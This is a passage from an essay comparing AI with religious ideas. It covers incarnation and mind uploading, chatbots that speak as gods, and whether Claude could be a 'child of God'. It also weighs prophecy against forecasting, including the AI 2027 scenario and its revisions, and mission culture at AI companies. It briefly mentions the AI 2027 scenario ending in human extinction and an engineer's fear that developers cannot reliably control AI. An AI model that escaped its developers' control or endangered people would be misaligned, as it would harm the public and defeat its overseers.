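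The two statements conflict less than they appear to. A state functionally mirrors fear if it affects a model's behaviour roughly as fear affects a person's. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) describes an experiment in which restricting an AI assistant triggered signs of "desperation". Researchers can find such a state without knowing whether anything feels it. Olah's findings therefore do not refute Leo's denial of experience, but no current test can confirm it either. Leo's claim about the body is easier to defend, at least if a body means living flesh. A data centre uses electricity and can overheat, but it has no childhood or old age.

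If Leo is right, a chatbot that writes "I am sad" resembles the Docetists' Christ, who only seemed to suffer. Krishna also cries for milk without being hungry, but he does it for his foster mother's sake, whereas a chatbot's stated sadness may do nothing except keep a customer talking.

### A mind copied out of flesh

Mind uploading reverses the direction of the Incarnation. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that the two match, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the layer beneath. At the end the skull is empty and the body dies, but Moravec supposed that the mind carries on in a computer. He thought that a person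 is a pattern and a process, and "the rest is mere jelly", so the patient would survive.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also thinks of a person as a pattern that persists while the matter in the body changes. But he argued that if a machine scanned someone's brain and ran a copy while the original was still alive, there would be two people, and destroying the original would look a lot like killing someone. He thought a person was more likely to survive if machinery replaced the brain a little at a time.

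Uploading fits the doctrine better than Olah's character does in one respect, because somebody exists beforehand and takes on a new form. Otherwise it reverses the doctrine. In John, the Word becomes flesh. The Son keeps what he was, adds a human nature and accepts hunger and death, whereas Moravec's patient leaves the body behind to become code and hopes to escape both. Critics sometimes compare uploading with Gnosticism, an ancient movement that considered matter evil and so denied that God could have a human body. The comparison is only partly fair, because a computer is as material as a brain and people can want to outlive their bodies without despising them.

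Christians also hope to outlive death and become more than they are now. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop whom the Holy See quotes, wrote that the Son of God "became man so that we might become God", meaning that human beings would share in God's life. Christians therefore object less to the ambition of uploading than to how it would come about. In paragraphs 115 to 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo contrasts the hope of salvation through technology with grace, the help God gives freely and people cannot earn or manufacture.

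That objection would stand even if uploading worked, since it does not depend on neuroscience. It also points to a difference that a non-believer can check. Nobody can own grace, at least in principle, but an uploaded mind would need a scanner, a computer and a constant power supply, and it could live only as long as someone paid the bills and chose to keep the machine on. But Leo's contrast gives no reason to think that a copy would lack a mind, and a person who does not believe in grace may reasonably prefer a technical chance of survival to none.

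### A chatbot that speaks as a god

Believers hold that Jesus and Krishna existed before the apps that speak as them, but there is no reason to think that either has entered an app. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, name GitaGPT and Text With Jesus among the religious chatbots now available. In a study published in August 2026, they asked Hindus what they thought of such systems and of AI-generated religious images and videos.

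The researchers interviewed 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh, ten men and five women aged 25 to 63. They recruited participants through their own contacts, Facebook groups and visits to Hindu communities, and chose people who already had some exposure to generative AI. The interviews took place over Zoom and averaged about 40 minutes. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

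Several participants liked using AI. A 29-year-old man said that worshippers picture their chosen deity during meditation, and that AI can make an image for those who cannot paint. He objected to a picture of the god Rama, but only because it showed Rama with very white skin, whereas the Ramayana describes him as dark. Another man said that caste rules forbade him to touch certain scriptures, so he asked AI about their contents and called this a "loophole".

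Attitudes changed when the deity appeared to speak. The 29-year-old said an encounter with a god has meaning because it follows years of discipline and devotion. In his view, an app that presents its answers as Krishna's imitates the encounter without either, and "borders on blasphemy". A 35-year-old man had tried a Gita chatbot and found its answers confident but generic. He pointed out that Krishna advises Arjuna in the scripture as someone who remembers their many earlier lives, and that a program cannot know anybody in that way.

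A third participant and his friends used to laugh at invented Krishna quotations on social media, which they called "Instagram Gita". Then he saw AI videos in which Krishna appeared to say such things, including a line about teenage heartbreak. He still knew the lines were not in the Gita, but laughing had become uncomfortable "because it feels like you are laughing at the deity". If other viewers react the same way, giving a false message a god's face and voice could protect it from ridicule even among people who know it is false.

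Fifteen volunteers cannot show how common that reaction is, and Das and colleagues state that they did not mean their findings to generalise. They nevertheless say that simulated divine encounters can count as blasphemous "in the Hindu faith", although their evidence is only one man's use of the word and several others' unease. The interviews are better evidence that people whose gods take many forms may not welcome one more in software, contrary to what an outsider might guess from reading about avatars. These participants accepted machine-made pictures but objected to machine-made speech.

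The researchers recommend that religious apps avoid speaking in the first person as a god or presenting an answer as a blessing or command. They think an "AI-generated" label is not enough. The case of the man who could no longer laugh supports their view, since he didn't need a label to know he was dealing with AI.

Catholics have a further reason for concern, because they teach that the Incarnation makes Jesus the only mediator between God and human beings. A chatbot that passes on messages from heaven would take his place. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant similarly feared that debating with an AI "may position the system between the user and God". That could happen even if the program never claimed to be a holy figure.

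### Whether a model could be a "child of God"

At a meeting in March 2026, Anthropic staff and the Christian leaders they hosted discussed whether Claude could be called a "child of God", according to The Washington Post. The answer depends on which of the phrase's several meanings the speaker has in mind.

Christians call Jesus the Son of God by nature, a sense that cannot apply to anything made. They also say that human beings become God's children by adoption, through communion with Christ. Adoption requires someone who can enter into a relationship with God, which raises again the dispute about whether a model has any inner life. More loosely, many Christians call every human being a child of God, meaning that each has a worth no one else may take away. This last meaning seems closest to what was at issue, since The Washington Post explains the phrase as implying "spiritual value beyond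 a machine". Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University and attended the meetings, said that sentience was not central to them.

Worth of this kind does not depend on ability, as theologians of disability insist about the image of God. Peters, in *Debating AI. Noreen Herzfeld asks*, examines a different view, derived from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, that people have dignity because they are rational. If intelligence is what counts, Peters asks, would a superintelligence deserve "superdignity"? Calling a model a child of God avoids that result, but it also means that the usual evidence, such as performance on a reasoning test, could not show whether Claude was God's child.

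Some Anthropic staff raised a more modest possibility than Claude being a child of God. One participant told The Washington Post that these staff were unwilling to dismiss the idea that Claude might be a creature and that its makers might have moral obligations towards it. Others at the company did not find this language useful. People already accept duties to creatures they would never call children of God. A farmer should not torment a pig, and most people say this is because the pig can suffer. If Claude can suffer, Anthropic has a duty not to make it suffer needlessly, whether or not any theologian considers it a child of God.

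### Who gains from the comparison

Talk of incarnation, or of a character come to life, can make a product seem more important than software and may make people more willing to accept what it does. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, one participant discussed Daily Thankful, in which an AI observes the user's personal life. Although the AI was still collecting information, the participant said that adding a religious meaning made the observation feel less intrusive and not like a violation of privacy. This is one person's account, not a measured effect, but it describes the kind of permission a company might hope to gain.

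The comparison can also draw attention away from the company. If Claude is somebody, people may ask what Claude wants or why Claude did something, and forget to ask who trained it. Olah's statement that models are "grown", unlike bridges and aeroplanes, could have the same effect, because we do not usually blame a gardener for the shape of a tree. But he also spoke of "what character we choose", which makes the developers responsible for that choice. Religious vocabulary does not always protect a company from blame, either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into Claude "through its constitution, its soul", referring to the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it trains Claude to have.

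Some of the people who speak this way are probably just unsure what they have made. The constitution, as quoted in *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, commits Anthropic to working towards a future in which AI systems receive "appropriate care and respect in light of the truth about their moral status", but leaves open what that truth is. The disagreement among staff in March also looks more like uncertainty than a prepared message, and the same participant said that some senior employees were visibly affected by the discussion. The company could still benefit, because customers may well prefer a chatbot whose makers worry about its soul.

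If people take the uncertainty seriously, they should scrutinize Anthropic more. If Claude turns out to be a creature that is owed duties, most of them would fall on the company, which trains it, sells its work and can shut it down.

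## Prophecy: forecasts of salvation and of the end

Commentators call people prophets of AI whether they promise an end to death or warn of an end to humanity. The word covers different activities. A prophet in the Hebrew Bible speaks on God's behalf, and often gives a warning that people can still act on. Jonah tells the city of Nineveh that it has forty days left. The people repent and God spares them, which angers Jonah. His warning worked even though the disaster he predicted never came. In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, a study of the Jehovah's Witnesses, Chryssides (2010) argues that biblical scholars do not share the common idea of prophecy as prediction that may fail.

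An apocalypse, from the Greek for "revelation", is a religious text that reveals how history will end. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* points out that ancient Jews and Christians found these texts encouraging during persecution. In these writings, God has already settled the outcome, so readers cannot prevent it and need only stay faithful until it comes.

A forecaster estimates how likely something is to happen by a given date and gives reasons that others can examine. Forecasters need no special gift or calling, because anyone with the same evidence could make the same forecast.

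One speaker can do all three, sometimes inconsistently. Someone might say that superintelligence is inevitable, will probably arrive by 2030, and will kill us unless we stop building it. The first and last claims conflict, because superintelligence isn't inevitable if people can stop building it.

### Evolution in the place of God

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares the story in Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular science books with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers begin with good people suffering under evil powers, while Moravec and Kurzweil begin with the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades.

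In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom, while in the modern books evolution takes God's place by producing ever faster technology. This leads to a "Singularity", when machines rapidly surpass human intelligence and mind uploading becomes possible. Uploaded minds live in robot bodies at first and later in virtual ones. The dead are resurrected too, because future computers will simulate them so closely that Moravec and Kurzweil count the simulations as the same people. A few writers with similar hopes disagree with parts of this account. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

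Both versions treat the outcome as certain, and this is their most important similarity. Kurzweil takes Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that governs all orderly systems, including human culture. The similarity does not prove him wrong, but it points to the step in his argument that most needs evidence, which is the move from a past trend to a law that guarantees the trend will continue.

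Geraci also claims that religious themes gave these writers cultural authority, and that prestige and money followed. His best evidence concerns the US government. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a national nanotechnology programme, which became law in 2003. Congress also doubled its spending on nanotechnology after advocacy "by Kurzweil and others". William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which hoped to make mind uploading possible. In 2007 a congressional committee published a report on nanotechnology that cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity. Singularity University, which taught from Kurzweil's books, opened at a NASA research park with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

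This shows that believers had access to powerful people, but it is much weaker evidence that their religious themes attracted the money. The doubled budget was for nanotechnology, which was also expected to produce new materials and medicines, so Congress might have funded it without hearing from Kurzweil. Applicants to Singularity University may have cared more about meeting people from Google than about living forever.

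Geraci himself reports some of the contrary evidence. He writes that Western robotics research mostly "does not and cannot depend upon" such promises. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas before. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books, but he recruited them through robotics websites, and hobbyists do not decide how research is funded. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine with more than 385,000 readers in engineering, ran a special report on the Singularity in which most contributors thought the event was centuries away or impossible.

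Geraci's Japanese examples suggest that religion can help people accept machines without promising a new world. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers.

### How a promise raises money

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect what happens to it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. Co-author Harro van Lente had earlier described a cycle in which promises turn into requirements.

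Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable. If enough people find the promise credible, pursuing the technology becomes a requirement, because companies that ignore it risk falling behind and researchers who ignore it look out of date. Companies and governments then pay for staff and equipment. This work makes the promised result more likely, and any progress helps promoters make a larger promise next time. Investors can keep this going without believing the promise themselves, as long as they think their rivals believe it.

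Brown and Michael (2003) explain in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep funding something that has not yet shown its value. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Altman acknowledged that the company might miss that goal, but once a chief executive names a month, managers can plan around it, investors can ask about it and competitors can try to reach the goal sooner.

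Moore's Law is an example of the cycle. Chip companies used the expected doubling to set their targets, and each spent heavily because it assumed the others would keep pace. The trend lasted partly because people planned for it. That weakens Kurzweil's case for a law of nature, since some of his evidence reflects spending and planning.

Promises often fail even when they attract funding. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype about a new field often proves "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Money can help solve a problem sooner, but only if the problem has a solution.

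Frightening forecasts can also start the cycle. If a government hears that a rival country may build superintelligence first, it has a reason to fund its own project, even if the person giving the warning wanted both countries to stop. None of this requires religious language, and a promise of cheaper batteries can raise money in the same way. But forecasts of salvation or extinction involve far larger stakes, which can seem to justify almost any expense.

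### A small chance of a vast stake

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should live as believers, because they could gain an infinite reward and would give up only a limited amount. Some arguments about AI have the same structure, with human survival or an end to death in place of heaven.

Suppose that a foundation has $10 million to give away. If malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, the money would save 2,000 people. An AI safety project also asks for the $10 million. Its backers say that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. To find the expected number of lives saved, multiply the number of people by the change in probability:

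8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

The project's expected benefit is four times that of the nets, although it will almost certainly make no difference. It would still match them if it reduced the risk by only one in four million. If its backers also count ten thousand trillion people in future generations, a reduction of one in five trillion would be enough. Nobody could detect a change that small, but it would justify taking money away from nets, schools and everything else.

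A founder who promises that superintelligence will end death can use the same calculation. If spending $10 million raises the chance of that outcome by one in a million, the expected benefit is also 8,000 lives. The foundation then has equally strong reasons to speed AI up and to slow it down.

People reason well about small probabilities when they have evidence for them. A family insures a house that will probably never burn down, and the insurer knows from fire records roughly how often houses do. The family also knows that the policy will pay out after a fire and won't cause one. If someone had good evidence that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5 per cent, and that a project would remove a thousandth of that risk, the expected saving would be 0.05 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 400,000 lives. Many people who warn about AI give probabilities at least this high. Calling their argument Pascalian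 does not answer it, so critics should examine the evidence for the 5 per cent and for the project.

The reasoning fails if nobody has argued for the probability. The backers in the example may have picked "one in a million" because it sounds modest. If the true figure is one in 100 billion, the project saves an expected 0.08 of a life, and the foundation should buy the nets. Even if a sceptic cannot prove that the figure is too high, that is not a reason to believe it.

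The argument also fails if the action makes some equally large catastrophe more likely. Pascal's critics replied that a different god might punish people for worshipping his. Similarly, slowing AI might delay a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Suppose the project lowers the chance of extinction by AI by one in a million but raises the chance of extinction by pandemic by two in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the project would cause a net 8,000 expected deaths. Both extinctions would kill the same number of people, so the decision depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, which is harder to estimate than either one.

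### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

A forecast should give a date and describe the event clearly enough for people to agree afterwards whether it happened. "AI will soon change everything" does neither, so it can never be proved wrong.

A forecast should also have a probability. About three in ten of the events that someone gives a 30 per cent chance should happen, so a single one failing to happen does not make the forecast a mistake. Forecasters can measure their accuracy with a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.36, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

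The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, publishes the results of its own predictions. Of the 69 forecasts with results, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is more honest than most commentary, but the forecasts don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a 48 per cent hit rate reflects skill at hard predictions or poor performance on easy ones.

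Forecasters should also revise in public when the evidence changes. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent, and warned that these guesses were unstable. But revision alone doesn't make something a forecast. Chryssides describes how the leadership of the Jehovah's Witnesses repeatedly changed its calculations about the last days. Forecasters also need to say which evidence changed their estimates, and it has to be evidence that could have changed them in the other direction.

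Kurzweil gives specific dates for his predictions. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by the end of the 1990s, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to computers, which did not happen. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, and has publicly bet on it, and he expects the Singularity in 2045.

He does less well on probability, because he usually predicts what will happen without saying how likely it is. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct, but he was marking his own work and had to decide what "essentially" meant. He has kept to 2029 for more than two decades, which is a fault only if he ignored evidence against it. Many forecasters who once thought the date absurdly early now give similar dates.

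### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the detailed scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario resembles an apocalypse because it ends with either human extinction or the settlement of space, but it also makes many predictions that readers can check.

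The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence than the team had. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a rapid takeoff had already moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. Others on the team had later medians.

The Irish Examiner reported that the team had since moved its forecasts later, to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and around 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their numerical measures was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

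By April, forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using the AI to code.

In August the group published a simple calculation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an automated coder around May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, the date moves to about November 2027. If programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast, as one set of measurements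 suggests, it moves to 2029. The assumptions may be wrong, but readers can change them and see how much each one affects the date.

The group made its largest revision on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. A company with such a system would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the system soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

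They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks investigating progress at Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

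The estimate is uncertain because METR obtained between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions, and at 1.1 AI's contribution would be small. 新智元 also notes that the public report leaves out the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their condition about a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but they should say beforehand what would count as one, or they could use it to excuse a failed forecast. Other forecasters had also changed their forecasts by then. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

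Several predictions of rapid progress had come true by December 2026. AI had taken over much of the work of programming, as *AI 2027* predicted for early 2026, and could often finish very large programming jobs when the results were easy to check. It was also speeding up AI research. The best Chinese models were a few months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the scenario. The August update also lists failed predictions. China had not merged its AI projects into one, leading American companies were less secure against intruders than predicted, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public thought about AI. The superhuman researcher and superintelligence had not arrived, but their forecast dates had not passed.

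Outsiders have also checked the predictions. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* judged 14 of 53 confirmed, another 13 ahead or on track, and 22 still emerging or too early to test. A forecaster at FutureSearch, whose team had studied the scenario before publication and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many details seemed "scarily close to our reality". *AI 2027* meets the tests for a forecast better than Kurzweil's books do because it gives probabilities, publishes its misses and has moved its dates in both directions.

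### When the date passes

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin reported a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

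In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists reported that the members, who had previously avoided attention, kept their faith and began to seek converts. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they see or do. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was wrong, and each new convert makes it easier to go on believing. The psychologists expected believers to respond this way only if they were deeply convinced, had made sacrifices that were hard to undo, supported one another, and faced the clear failure of a specific prediction.

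Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that most of this was false. The group had sought recruits for months before the flood date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead wrote to magazines about her messages and announced a book of her teachings. The researchers' own notes describe him telling a group of boys that only 144,000 people would be saved.

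The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin gave Riecken a high spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and urged him to keep faith. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials.

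The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She taught new followers for decades, and they later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in them.

The archive makes the case almost useless as evidence of how believers behave when left alone. It is less clear that the researchers knew their main claims were false, as Kelly alleges. Their notes contain facts that contradict the book, but they may have recorded those facts and misjudged what they meant. Some belief also survived, since the members kept hoping for several days, and Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in extraterrestrial messages long after they gave up the flood prophecy.

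Most studies of other groups also count against Festinger's claim that failed prophecies lead to more recruiting. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, and none of these studies found such an increase. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Kelly had already challenged the common view that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. Part of the problem is that scholars can more easily study surviving groups than ones that have disbanded.

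Cognitive dissonance theory has other evidence behind it. A column reproduced in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) replies that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since 1956. In one, Christians who accepted an article arguing that Jesus was not the Son of God later believed more strongly that he was. The column also denies that the theory ever predicted that beliefs would always strengthen in this way or stay stronger.

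If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, we can't assume from Festinger's book that the people who predicted one will become more fervent. They might lose interest, as most of Martin's followers did, or give up the date but keep the beliefs behind it, as Martin did. Good forecasters sometimes do the latter too, because an event that doesn't happen by the predicted date may still happen later. To find out whether the wider belief depends on evidence, one could ask them now what would convince them that superintelligence is not close at all.

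### AI in the Book of Revelation

Preachers who find AI in the Bible rarely take that kind of risk. In *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal on Joseph Hutchinson, pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began a Sunday sermon with the Book of Revelation, argued that AI had a place in the end times and warned that "AI wants to be God". Questions from his congregation of about 150 had prompted the sermon. He said that in some fifty years of preaching, no other subject, including wars and the economy, had made his congregants so anxious.

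In Revelation 13, a beast gives breath to an image so that it can speak, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. A reader might easily think of AI. Earlier preachers identified the mark with barcodes and credit cards. In the interview with Brickell, Singler says that Christians who connect AI with the Antichrist or the Second Coming are fitting it into timelines they already have. The investor Peter Thiel, who has lectured on the Antichrist, draws on the same tradition.

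Hutchinson also told Higgins that secular warnings help him, because the more people see others "projecting doom and despair", the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. Hutchinson gains authority from technologists, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil gained theirs partly from religious themes. But an engineer's fear of AI because its developers cannot reliably control it is not evidence that Revelation predicted it. The engineer could be right even if the pastor has misread the Bible, and if the danger passes, the pastor can still say that the end is coming by other means.

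## Mission and devotion inside AI companies

Sam Altman used religion as a model for founders two years before he co-founded OpenAI. In *Successful people*, a 2013 blog post, he repeated a saying he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, which ranks people who create countries above people who create companies, and people who create religions above both. Altman added that the most successful founders want to make "something closer to a religion" and end up with a company because that turns out to be the simplest route.

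Altman ended the short post by writing that big companies don't generally come from pivots (abrupt changes of plan). He thought this was mostly because of the founders' sense of mission. He was praising founders for sticking to an aim, and he did not mention worship or obedience. But people who join a company for its mission may also accept lower pay and trust the founder more, so founders have a reason to offer a mission.

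Karen Hao, a journalist and author of the OpenAI history *Empire of AI* (2025), thinks Sam Altman deliberately used a mission to recruit researchers. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she says that Google already employed much of the best research talent and OpenAI could not compete on money, so Altman made it a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to an unsigned summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, programmers took significant pay cuts to join, and the pitch was "You're going to save the world." Hao infers Altman's motive from how useful the mission turned out to be, but he could have believed in it and also seen that it would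 attract researchers.

### Insiders, phrases and rites

When OpenAI took up AGI as its goal, scientists looked down on the term, so the company attracted what Hao calls "a small group of self-identified AGI believers". People who share the experience of being scorned for an idea may find it easier to dismiss the next critic. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI's staff live in echo chambers, and that people she had followed for years changed their beliefs dramatically after joining. She thinks they were drawn in because so many clever, respected colleagues talked the same way. But staff also see new models before the public does, and some may have changed their minds because of what the models could do.

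A company can offer inside knowledge without using religious language. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI when an Anthropic co-founder took him aside. The co-founder said that "the serious people" in Washington were watching AI closely, and added, "They trust me." Vendrov writes that, in retrospect, this was when he decided to join Anthropic. He was a junior employee, and he warns that he is recalling only the gist of conversations.

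OpenAI's best-known phrase came from Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and former chief scientist. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that Sutskever kept telling colleagues to "feel the AGI" and led them in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. The phrase asks for a conviction where a forecaster would ask for a probability, so it is hard to answer with evidence. Visitors to OpenAI's offices also met a mandala, a spiritual picture of the universe, made of circuits and copper wire, according to the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*

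Some of this is probably office humour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives twice-monthly talks "jokingly known as 'Dario Vision Quests'", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The joke suggests that staff have noticed the resemblance to a religion and can laugh at it, though they may still take the talks seriously.

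Sutskever's plans for a shelter are harder to dismiss as a joke. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) draws on excerpts from Hao's book in which Sutskever tells his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He wanted it for protection, because he expected governments to want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger, and he said that entering it would be optional. A researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever and others believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture", the event in which, according to some evangelical Christians, Christ will take believers up to heaven. The word is the researcher's description of Sutskever's beliefs, though writers often attribute it to Sutskever himself.

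Sutskever's colleagues had ordinary reasons to think he could see further than they could. He had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many experts treat as the start of modern AI. In Weber's account, charismatic leaders keep their authority only while followers see proof of their gift. Each new model that did what Sutskever had predicted would count as such proof, but also as evidence of expertise. Deference becomes a problem when staff extend it to subjects on which the leader has no track record, such as how governments would behave after AGI.

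### How demands screen out the half-hearted

People who give up pay for a mission show that they care about it. They may also make the group stronger, for a reason economists first worked out for churches. A congregation gives its members friendship, help and good singing, and free riders, such as members who turn up only at Christmas, enjoy some of this without contributing much. Research teams have free riders too, since everyone shares in the team's success.

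In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone modelled religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation, and argued that even perfectly rational members could gain from self-sacrifice and strange rules. Strict rules about dress, diet or entertainment burden half-hearted members most, because they get more of their enjoyment outside the group. When they leave, the group's average commitment rises. In a passage quoted by Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008), Iannaccone writes that potential members must "participate fully or not at all". He assumed no special religious motive and also applied the model to work groups.

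In a hypothetical laboratory, 60 devoted researchers each put in 10 units of effort and 40 half-hearted ones each put in 2, for an average of 6.8. Each unit of average effort is worth $10,000 a year to every member through shared success and better colleagues, so everyone gets $68,000 of value on top of a salary they could earn elsewhere. Members can also do outside consulting, which earns a devoted researcher $5,000 a year and a half-hearted one $110,000. The laboratory then bans consulting.

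| Yearly value, apart from salary | Devoted researcher | Half-hearted researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, consulting allowed | $73,000 | $178,000 |
| Leaves and consults | $5,000 | $110,000 |
| Stays under the ban, while all 100 remain | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| Stays under the ban, after the other half-hearted researchers leave | $100,000 | about $98,700 |

A half-hearted researcher does better by leaving, even if they could be the only free rider in a hard-working team. Once these researchers leave, average effort rises to 10, and each devoted researcher is $27,000 better off than before the ban, although the ban itself produced nothing. A $20,000 membership fee would not have made the half-hearted researchers leave, because they could still have consulted after paying it and would have come out $48,000 ahead by staying.

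*Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory test of the idea. Volunteers divided money between themselves and a group, and the experimenters multiplied whatever went to the group. The volunteers could also choose a group that destroyed part of what its members kept. In the strictest groups, members received only 55 cents for each dollar they kept. More than half of the people the researchers had classed as cooperators chose to give up private earnings this way, and non-cooperators overwhelmingly refused. Members contributed about 85 per cent of their money in the strictest groups, 35 per cent in the moderate ones and 15 per cent in the least strict. Some of that gap must come from the lower reward for keeping money, so the percentages do not measure only the effect of screening out non-cooperators. But the volunteers had no shared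 creed, which suggests that sacrifice can strengthen a group without religious language.

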